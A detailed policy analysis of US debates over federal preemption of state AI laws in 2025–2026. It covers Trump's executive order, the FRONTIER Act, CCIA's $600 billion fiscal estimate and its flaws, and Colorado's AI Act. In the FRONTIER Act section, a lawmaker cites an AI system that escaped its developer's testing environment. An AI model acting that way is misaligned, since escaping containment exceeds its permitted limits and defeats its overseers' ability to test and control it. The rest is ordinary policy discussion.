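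The second step is doubtful because it assumes that a model's output was true before the developer changed it. A loan applicant's risk score is a prediction, and a developer who changes it to treat two groups more evenly may make it less or more accurate. The theory also applies to few state laws. The FTC could not use it, for example, against a state that requires a laboratory to publish a safety plan. By the time the FTC voted, Colorado had replaced its 2024 act after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. No court had ruled.

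### The framework of March 2026

The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a legislative recommendation, which the White House published on 20 March 2026. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) described a four-page document not tied to any particular bill. In its central sentence, the White House asks Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and to set "a minimally burdensome national standard", "not fifty discordant ones". The wording follows the order closely and assumes the burden exists, without saying which laws impose it or how large it is. According to a law firm's summary by Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the framework also warns against vague standards and open-ended liability.

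The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) touches on the dangers of frontier models. It recommends that national security agencies acquire the technical skill to understand these models and plan to mitigate "potential concerns", partly by consulting the developers. The recommendation is close to what CNAS, the think tank behind the disaster warning, had proposed a year earlier, and it puts no duty on any company. The accompanying release, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), acknowledges that some Americans are uneasy about AI and says federal leadership is needed to secure their trust. The administration therefore accepted the premise of the disaster warning, that public trust matters to winning the race, but applied it to children's wellbeing and electricity bills.

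Supporters interpreted the framework differently. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* described it as part of an "AI Cold War" with China. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wanted Congress to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Under that distinction, a state law that only required laboratories to publish their safety plans would be acceptable.

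The White House had already opposed a bill of this kind. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former Google sales manager, sponsored HB 286, which applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fell on those earning at least $500 million a year, who would have had to publish a safety plan, report incidents to the state within 15 days and publish a child-protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

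This episode shows the administration's position more clearly than the order does. HB 286 would have bound a few very rich companies and no start-ups, it had nothing to do with ideological bias, and part of it protected children, a subject the order had promised to leave to the states. The order's complaints about start-ups and bias therefore do not support the letter. The letter could be defended on the ground that Washington wanted no state to legislate on frontier models before Congress did, but that is an objection to any state rule, however light. Utah Republicans do not seem to have held the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

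### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June

Sacks told Bloomberg in March that Congress could pass a bipartisan bill within months. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that they had not yet introduced as a bill. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but left them free to regulate how people use it.

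Unlike Cruz's moratorium, the draft would have set federal rules in place of the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and the most powerful models would have had to publish a safety plan, disclose the risks they had assessed before each release, and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, and companies that broke the rules could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audits and transparency rules would have expired along with the freeze after three years, unless Congress renewed them.

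Both sides found fault with it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the bill turned a floor under state legislation into a "federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

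Their worry was plausible, because lawyers disagreed about what the draft did. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the three state frontier safety laws, in California, New York and Illinois. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reported that it would not override them. The line between building a model and using it can be unclear, because a state rule requiring a developer to test its chatbot for harm to users covers both.

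### The FRONTIER Act of July

Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the project to its frontier provisions and introduced them on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the sponsors make both camps' arguments. Obernolte promises clear rules that keep the United States ahead. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cites an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and concludes that guardrails and innovation are both necessary to stay ahead of adversaries.

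Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the duties rise with the size of the developer.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
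| Very large frontier | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The outside verifier has to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, and the bill supplies a test. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions suffice when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable one that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. Written out, the test is roughly

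p(benefit) × size of benefit > p(catastrophe) × size of catastrophe.

Cruz, Sacks and the drafters of the order never made this comparison when they ranked regulation as a greater threat than disaster. Putting the comparison in a statute does not supply the probabilities. A verifier would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and a company could always claim very large benefits. But the test could come out in favor of release, so accelerationists who are confident about the benefits of AI have less to fear from it than from a rule based only on harm.

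The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Fines would run up to $10 million per violation per day. This procedure would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. An accelerationist might value that limit because it would bind a future president who wanted to shut down laboratories after a disaster.

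Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors and control over what state agencies buy. Trahan's summary names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The text does not define "new", so a company and a state could argue over whether a law already in force counts.

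The FRONTIER Act's preemption is much narrower than the June freeze and, unlike the freeze, has no end date. It is also almost the reverse of what Trump had asked for. The bill would displace three laws that bind the richest developers but leave in place Colorado's act, the only state law that the order names, because rules against discrimination in hiring and lending fall outside all three areas. Trump objected to the patchwork of state laws on behalf of start-ups, but they would face the same state laws after the bill passed as before. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees.

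### The "DMV for AI" and the voluntary accord

In August Sacks, who had by then left the White House, attacked a different kind of federal rule, a proposal by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for a body that would test powerful models before release. Supporters compared the body with FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. On the *All-In* podcast, in remarks that the partisan site Freedom Bunker reproduces at length, he predicted a queue for testing. He said "China's gonna win if we do this", arguing that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products.

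The strength of this argument depends on how long approval takes. If the best American model is *L* months ahead and every release waits *d* months for approval, the lead in released models falls to *L − d*. It does not keep falling with each new model, because a laboratory can train the next one while the last awaits approval. With Epoch AI's average gap of seven months, a one-month test would leave a lead of six months. A two-year wait of the kind Sacks had in mind would put China well ahead. But he gave no reason to expect that testing software would take as long as testing a drug, and a firm could run many of the tests before the model was finished. He is right that an understaffed office can turn a month into a year, and that a company earns nothing from a model awaiting approval.

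Kahn (2026) replied in the Fortune article *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but it answers only part of the objection. An industry can do well for decades under slow approvals if its main rivals face similar ones, and Sacks's complaint is that Chinese laboratories would not face them.

The objection does not apply to the FRONTIER Act. A company could release a model without waiting for permission, and the government would have to act to stop it. Even a suspension would hurt the country less than the company, because the US lead depends on the best American model available. If Commerce stopped OpenAI's newest model for 45 days, Anthropic's and Google's would still be on sale.

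Sacks also repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic answers that it has supported exemptions for smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act also includes such exemptions, although its audits could still burden a firm with less money than OpenAI once it crossed the billion-dollar threshold.

By September some of the companies had moved further than Sacks. Reuters reported that month, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, that OpenAI wanted binding federal regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Senate sixteen months earlier that mandatory approval before release would be "disastrous". The two positions are compatible, because a rule can be mandatory without requiring approval. But it is hard to cite a company that asks Congress for binding rules as support for the claim that safety mandates are worse for American firms than accidents.

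On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it cannot be enforced in court and does not affect state law.

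The accord and the FRONTIER Act share the same main idea, that an outsider should check whether a company follows its own safety rules. Now that the White House has asked six companies to hire auditors, it can't easily argue that auditing by itself would lose the race. An accelerationist can still distinguish the two by the penalty, because a company can drop a voluntary audit that turns out to be slow or foolish. Someone worried about disaster can reply that the company most likely to drop its audit may be the one that most needs it.

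### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that changes Section 9 to floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws stand. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

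Democrats will control the House calendar from January, so a bill that simply overrides state law has little chance there. Trahan's version would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. She had not published the full text by the end of November. Meanwhile, states can keep legislating, and Democrats also won full control of six more state governments. Connecticut had already passed a broad AI law in the spring over the objections of CCIA, the technology trade association, which wrote to ask for a veto and warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment".

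### Three things called preemption

People on every side of these fights use the word preemption, and they mean at least three different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | State rules for frontier developers | What a national developer must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | The 2025 moratorium | Suspended | No AI-specific rules |
| One federal rule | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incident reports | The federal rule |
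| A federal minimum | Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Survive where stricter | The federal rule plus any stricter state rule |

The complaint about the patchwork of state laws supports the second row. The complaint that safety mandates slow laboratories down supports the first row, or the "minimally burdensome" standard Trump wants, which is close to the first row. The order relies almost entirely on the patchwork complaint. The letter to Utah makes sense only as a complaint about mandates, or on the view that no state should act. Anyone who favors the first row therefore has to show that the burden of audits and incident reports outweighs the harm from the accidents they might prevent, and neither the order nor the framework's preemption sentence includes that argument.

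A federal minimum, or floor, gives the industry the least. Suppose state rules differ only in strictness, with levels *s₁* to *s₅₀*, and the federal minimum is *F*. A company that sells everywhere has to meet the highest of them, max(*F*, *s₁*, …, *s₅₀*), and adding *F* can never lower that number. A floor removes only the weaker laws, which a company following the strictest one already satisfies. The accelerationists are right about this, and the usual description of floor preemption as a compromise overstates what it offers the industry. A floor would save companies some duplicate paperwork and protect people in states without a law.

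Laws also differ in more than strictness. A state might require faster incident reports than the federal act but cover fewer kinds of incident, and somebody would have to decide whether that is "more protective". At a December panel that Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Butler said Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts. States would then have little reason to go further, so a high enough floor might work much like a single national rule, but at the level accelerationists like least.

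On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said that the industry's aim was not "preemption for its own sake" but a harmonized national approach. As an example of a real conflict, he cited online safety law, which tells companies to verify users' ages but also restricts the personal information they may collect to do it. This is a good example, better than any in Trump's order. But Section 9 of the July bill leaves age verification, among other subjects, to the states, and the order likewise tells Trump's advisers not to propose preempting state child-safety laws.

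## The estimate that preemption would save $600 billion

Few supporters of preemption have tried to measure the harm they expect from state laws. On 28 November 2025, while House Republicans still hoped to attach preemption to the defense bill, Schruers's trade association, CCIA, published an estimate by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener. He estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. CFO Dive reported the figure and noted that CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. A few days later, S&P Global (2025) repeated it as the saving from a ten-year pause in state rules. The critics S&P quoted raised concerns about children, workers and privacy, but none questioned the number.

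Wagener gets $39 billion of the total from cheaper federal contracts and $561 billion from higher tax receipts. Most of the $600 billion comes from his assumption that state laws have a modest effect on contractors but an enormous one on the economy as a whole.

### Cheaper contracts

In fiscal year 2024 the federal government spent about $126 billion on professional services, such as consulting, accounting and legal work. Wagener rounds this up to $1.3 trillion over ten years. He takes from another CCIA report the finding that workers who use AI tools are 15 percent more productive, and he assumes that uniform national rules would raise AI adoption at these firms by 20 percent. The saving is then

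0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and 0.03 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion.

The estimate requires contractors to pass the whole gain on to the government, which Wagener thinks competitive bidding would force them to do. He also applies the full 3 percent from the first year, although adoption would take time to rise.

Wagener gives a source for the 15 percent but not for the 20 percent, which he supports with hypothetical cases, such as a firm that has to certify one AI model for California and another for New York, or keep its offices in two states from working together. He does not name a contractor that has done either.

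### Higher tax receipts

For the larger sum Wagener relies on the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, forecast for the group that AI will make American GDP 1.5 percent larger by 2035 than it would be without AI. His method comes down to one multiplication:

gain in productivity = share of GDP affected × cost savings × adoption rate.

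Arnon estimates that AI could do a large part of the work behind 40 percent of labor income, and that firms will find it worth automating 23 percent of that. The affected share would then be just under 10 percent of GDP. He assumes that AI cuts labor costs on the affected work by about 25 percent at first and 40 percent eventually. He models the pace of adoption on that of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing.

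Wagener applies the 1.5 percent to the GDP that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the agency that makes budget forecasts for Congress, projects for 2035. The result is about $660 billion of extra output in that year. He spreads the growth evenly over the decade and multiplies each year's extra output by 17.3 percent, the average share of GDP that the government has collected in revenue. That rate is reasonable, since CBO (2026) gives the same 50-year average and expects slightly more in 2036. Selected rows from his table, in billions of dollars, look like this:

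| Year | GDP without preemption (CBO baseline) | GDP with preemption | Extra GDP | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 31,341 | 31,388 | 47 | 8 |
| 2030 | 36,394 | 36,666 | 272 | 47 |
| 2035 | 43,936 | 44,595 | 659 | 114 |
| Ten-year total | | | 3,244 | 561 |

The mistake is in the second column. Wagener uses the CBO baseline as the economy without preemption and adds Arnon's entire gain from AI to get the economy with preemption. But Arnon's 1.5 percent is the difference between an economy with AI and one without it. Wagener therefore credits preemption with the whole gain, as if state laws would otherwise eliminate it.

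Other estimates of AI's effect on the budget show how large the error is. Arnon himself gives a "very preliminary" estimate that all uses of AI would lower deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, applied CBO's published rules of thumb to Arnon's productivity path and found about $435 billion less federal debt by 2035. Deficits and revenue differ, because growth also tends to raise interest rates and companies can deduct what they invest in AI. Still, the $561 billion that CCIA attributes to preemption alone is more than either estimate attributes to all uses of AI.

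Wagener makes a smaller error by spreading the gain evenly, adding about 0.15 percentage points to growth every year. Arnon expects AI to add only 0.09 points in 2027 and to peak at around 0.2 points in 2032. Interpolating between Arnon's figures lowers the ten-year total to roughly $500 billion.

### A correction with CCIA's own assumption

A fairer estimate would count only the part of AI's gain that depends on preemption. CCIA already assumes that uniform rules raise adoption among contractors by 20 percent. Arnon's formula multiplies the gain by the adoption rate, so the same 20 percent can be used in the revenue calculation. The result depends on whether Arnon's forecast describes a country with preemption or without it.

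If he assumes uniform rules, the $561 billion is the revenue with preemption. Without it, adoption would be lower by a factor of 1.2, and preemption would be worth

561 × (1 − 1/1.2) ≈ $94 billion.

If his forecast already allows for differing state laws, preemption would add a fifth on top:

561 × 0.2 ≈ $112 billion.

Adding the $39 billion from contracts gives a total of $133 billion or $151 billion, about a quarter of the published figure at most.

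Arnon never mentions state law or regulation, so he doesn't say which case applies. States wrote few laws aimed specifically at personal computers or cloud services, so his forecast is probably closer to the case of uniform rules, and $94 billion is the better guess of the two.

The 20 percent is still an assumption, and its meaning is unclear. Wagener's wording suggests 20 percent more users than there would otherwise be, and the correction treats it that way. But his calculation for contractors gives exactly 3 percent only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. Arnon cites a survey in which about 26 percent of workers used generative AI at work in late 2024. Increasing that share by 20 percent would add only about five workers in every 100, which would reduce the contract saving to around $10 billion.

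The other reading is more favorable to CCIA on revenue. Arnon finds that 40 to 50 percent of workers typically use a major new technology by the end of its first decade. If AI reached 45 percent with preemption and 25 percent without it, the country would lose about 44 percent of the gain without preemption, or roughly $250 billion in revenue. Adding the $39 billion brings the total to a little under half of the $600 billion. This is the most generous version of CCIA's assumption that is still consistent, and it requires state laws to keep one worker in five from using AI.

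### What the budget baseline already contains

CBO's baseline has become harder to defend as the case without preemption since November 2025. CBO's forecasts assume that tax and spending laws stay broadly as they are. Its February 2026 outlook reflects laws in place on 3 December 2025, five days after CCIA's estimate and eight days before Trump signed his executive order. At that point there was no federal preemption, and dozens of states had AI laws. CBO nonetheless expects productivity to grow faster as businesses adopt generative AI. AEI, a conservative think tank, puts the boost in CBO's forecast at 0.1 percentage points a year. *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out* (Bove, 2026) reports that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

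CBO's forecast can't show that state AI laws are harmless, because CBO was not estimating their effect. CBO also lists growth from AI among its main uncertainties. But even without preemption, CBO's economists expect about two-thirds of the gain that Arnon forecasts, whereas CCIA's table shows none of that gain.

Wagener probably did not count the same growth twice. The last full outlook available when he wrote, CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (January 2025), did not highlight generative AI as a factor, according to Gaudette and Moller. But repeating his calculation on the 2026 baseline would add Arnon's gain to a forecast that already includes much of it.

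CCIA also wants Congress to include the $600 billion in the official cost estimate, or score, for a preemption bill. CBO (2026) explains that its conventional estimates leave out revenue changes caused by a larger or smaller economy, so the $561 billion would not appear in a conventional score even if it were correct.

### The claim that the estimate is conservative

Wagener calls his figures conservative. He leaves out savings on federal services other than professional ones, ignores future improvements in AI, and uses the lowest of four forecasts he considers leading. That forecast, from Penn Wharton, implies $660 billion of extra annual output. The others, from McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and the investment firm Vanguard, imply between $2.9 trillion and $5.3 trillion.

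He is right that Penn Wharton's estimate is near the low end. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), from the education arm of an investment firm, lists several estimates of gains of 5 percent or more over 10 to 20 years. It also lists a lower estimate, 0.7 percent over 10 years, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose framework Arnon adapted.

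These points concern how much AI will add to the economy, but the estimate goes wrong on the share of that gain that state laws put at risk. A larger forecast does make any given share worth more. If Arnon's forecast assumes uniform rules and preemption accounts for a sixth of the gain, using Acemoglu's forecast instead lowers the revenue to about $44 billion. Using Goldman Sachs's $4.5 trillion raises it to roughly $640 billion, more than CCIA claimed. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy could therefore reach CCIA's number without CCIA's mistake, but they would still need evidence for the 20 percent.

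Wagener's best answer to the charge that he credits preemption with everything comes in a different passage. Without preemption, he writes, adoption would slow significantly, "pushing most of the domestic benefits of AI further into the future" and beyond the ten years that budget estimates cover. On this account state laws delay the gain without destroying it, so the question is how long the delay would have to be. Wagener's own table gives an answer if every year's gain arrives later by the same amount:

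| Nationwide delay in AI's gains | Federal revenue lost, 2026–2035 | Share of the $561 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $97 billion | 17% |
| 2 years | $186 billion | 33% |
| 3 years | $266 billion | 47% |
| 4 years | $337 billion | 60% |
| 10 years | $561 billion | 100% |

The whole country would have to fall more than three years behind to lose "most" of the benefits. Losing the full $561 billion would require a ten-year delay in every state, including those that pass no AI law. The corrected figure of $94 billion is about what a one-year delay would cost.

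To explain how state laws could cause a delay of that length, Wagener describes three ways they could slow adoption. Vendors would spend time on state-specific features and contracts, each state would become a smaller market, and the risk of lawsuits would raise insurance costs or make some tools uninsurable. The last is the most serious, because one large state that allows private lawsuits could make insurers wary across the country. He then projects that every state will pass two or three AI laws a year, each in conflict with some other state's, until adoption slows "to a crawl". That projection treats all AI laws as equally burdensome. According to CFO Dive, the Transparency Coalition, a group that favors regulation, found that deepfakes and chatbot safety were the most pressing subjects of state AI legislation in 2025. A law against deepfakes does little to stop an accountant from using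 AI. Wagener also doesn't name any two state laws that conflict.

An earlier version of the estimate shows how much it depends on Wagener's choices. In May 2025, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* put the benefit at up to $269 billion. Wagener assumed a productivity gain of 25 percent, which produced a contract saving of $65 billion, and used a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. He counted that growth as a flat $120 billion a year, which produced $204 billion in revenue. By November he had cut the productivity gain to 15 percent and chosen a much lower growth forecast, but he now let each year's growth build on the last. The total more than doubled, even though both of his assumptions about AI had become more cautious. Growth does accumulate, so the May method had understated the effect of its own forecast.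 In both versions he credited preemption with all of AI's effect on growth, and he called the contract saving "very conservative" in May and "conservative" in November.

### What the estimate leaves out

CCIA estimates how widely businesses adopt AI and how much tax the government collects as a result. Wagener also says that preemption would help the United States beat China, but his $561 billion figure would be the same whether Chinese laboratories were behind or ahead. Wider adoption might still help the US lead by increasing developers' revenue, but CCIA does not estimate that effect, and the extra GDP in its table can't be converted into months of lead.

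The estimate also includes no benefits from state laws. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told S&P Global that a framework for AI regulation is critical to consumer trust and to innovation. If she is right, some rules would raise adoption, and the 20 percent would be too high or might even have the wrong sign. But Purser wants a federal framework, so her argument supports a national standard more than leaving the matter to the states.

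Wagener makes no allowance for accidents either. In his model, a state law that prevented a disaster would appear only as a cost, through lower adoption. The delay table applies equally to a slowdown caused by an accident. If a serious AI failure made customers and legislators wary enough to set adoption back three years, the Treasury would lose about $266 billion by CCIA's arithmetic, not counting the direct damage. That is nearly three times the corrected $94 billion, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because CCIA treats the harm from state laws as certain and a disaster might never happen. CCIA estimates neither the chance of a disaster nor how much state laws reduce it.

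## Colorado's AI Act and the job losses projected from it

While CCIA's $600 billion estimate covers every state AI law at once, the complaint about Colorado concerns a single law with specific duties. SB 24-205, the automated-decision law that Executive Order 14365 singled out, would have applied to many ordinary businesses, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. The original law is the best American example for the argument that regulation is the greater threat, and business groups have used it to project job losses for the whole country.

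### What the Act required

The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that businesses use in consequential decisions. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) defined these as decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, a job, a loan or other financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help. The Act would have covered a company that used AI to screen résumés but not one that used it to time marketing emails.

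Most of the duties would have fallen on deployers. A bank that bought loan-screening software would have had to adopt a risk-management policy and assess the system's impact every year. It would also have had to tell applicants that AI was involved, explain any refusal, and let them correct their data and appeal to a human. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that deployers would have had to publish a statement about the systems they used. If they discovered that one had discriminated, they would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

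Developers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. According to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law presumed that a developer had done so if it met certain requirements, such as giving deployers specified information about the system, including the kinds of training data, known limitations and test results.

Enforcement was milder than critics of the patchwork sometimes suggest. Gibson Dunn's *Colorado's Mile High AI Act* explains that only the attorney general could enforce the law, individuals could not sue under it, and a deployer could defend itself by showing that it followed a recognized risk framework. The Colorado General Assembly's fiscal note (2024) put the civil penalty at up to $20,000 per violation, which could still add up quickly for a firm that made thousands of decisions a month.

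### The objections and the retreat

Critics had two main objections to the act's text. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* argued that nobody could tell how much AI had to contribute to a decision before the law applied, so even software that filtered out incomplete job applications might be covered. It also objected to the disparate-impact standard, because plaintiffs in most Colorado discrimination cases have to prove intent.

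The complaint about vagueness has some support. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report for the Common Sense Institute, sorts 31 uses of AI by whether the Act would cover them. It lists "maybe" for dating apps and for software that transcribes a doctor's conversations with patients. It marks choosing which ads to show someone as covered, although most ads don't seem to affect any of the eight things on the list. The institute is a research group that calls itself a "leading voice for free enterprise", so its economists may have read the Act broadly, but a cautious company lawyer might do the same.

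Governor Polis signed the bill "with reservations" while industry groups urged him to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). In a letter quoted in Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could "tamper innovation and deter competition". Pluribus News reported that he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect. He later supported a federal moratorium on such laws, according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*.

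Legislators tried and failed to amend the Act in 2025. In a special session that August, they could agree only to delay its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the governor's office then led a working group that included industry and consumer representatives, and the group produced a much narrower draft in March 2026.

xAI sued on 9 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the court docket, lists claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the guarantees of due process and equal protection. The Commerce Clause claim, that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states, is the closest to the patchwork complaint. But when the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, it argued only that the Act was itself discriminatory, because it pushed firms to adjust their systems by race and exempted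 discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quoted an assistant attorney general, Harmeet Dhillon, on "woke DEI ideology". Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* describes this as apparently the government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since Trump's order. Its argument would not touch a law that burdened companies just as heavily without mentioning discrimination.

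No court has ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that bars Colorado from enforcing the Act, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI can file that request until 28 days after the state finishes its rules. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the only later docket entries by 16 November concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. The replacement law could therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 with nobody able to enforce it.

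The Colorado House passed that replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 on 9 May (PPC Land, *Colorado passes SB 26-189*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, and according to Morrison Foerster (2026), the 2024 Act will never take effect. The table draws mainly on DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) and Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*.

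| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | "High-risk" AI used in consequential decisions | Technology that uses personal data to "materially influence" a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk-management program and yearly impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Explanation, correction and human review after a refusal | Required | Required |
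| Lawsuits by individuals | Not under the Act | No new right to sue |
| Start date | February 2026, then June 2026; never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

People can still sue over discrimination under older laws, and the new act sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers (Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). James Coleman, one of the act's sponsors, called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with" (Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

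Two years of attempts to repair the Act are better evidence against it than any economic model. Legislators from both parties, and the governor who had signed it, concluded that its duties were too heavy. The accelerationist can fairly add that firms had to prepare for it anyway. In the spring, Proskauer's lawyers were still telling employers to plan for 30 June, so companies that followed this advice spent money on a law that disappeared 47 days before it was due to take effect.

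The same history weakens the argument for preemption, though, because Colorado reversed itself without an act of Congress. It is hard to say how much federal pressure contributed. The working group finished its draft before xAI or the Justice Department went to court, but Trump's order was already three months old. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on anything except delaying the law, and the lawsuit may have helped them finish.

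### Where the 40,000 jobs come from

Critics most often quote an estimate that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion because of the Act. Young and colleagues produced it in August 2025 with REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. They assumed that the Act would raise production costs by 1 percent in finance, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services, then used the model to estimate how the higher costs would affect prices, investment and hiring.

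| Sector | Jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Health care | Over 13,300 |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | Over 11,000 |
| Financial services | Nearly 10,000 |
| Insurance | Nearly 2,600 |
| Education | Over 1,440 |
| Legal services | Over 1,000 |

The 1 percent cost increase is an assumption. The report gives three reasons for choosing it: data were limited, the figure was meant to be conservative, and it would show that even a small cost could do significant damage. These reasons justify an illustration of what would happen if the Act raised costs by 1 percent, but they are not evidence that it would have done so.

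The $7 billion is the projected loss of output for 2030 alone. Output is larger than GDP because it counts sales between businesses as well as final sales. The projected loss of GDP is a little over $4 billion.

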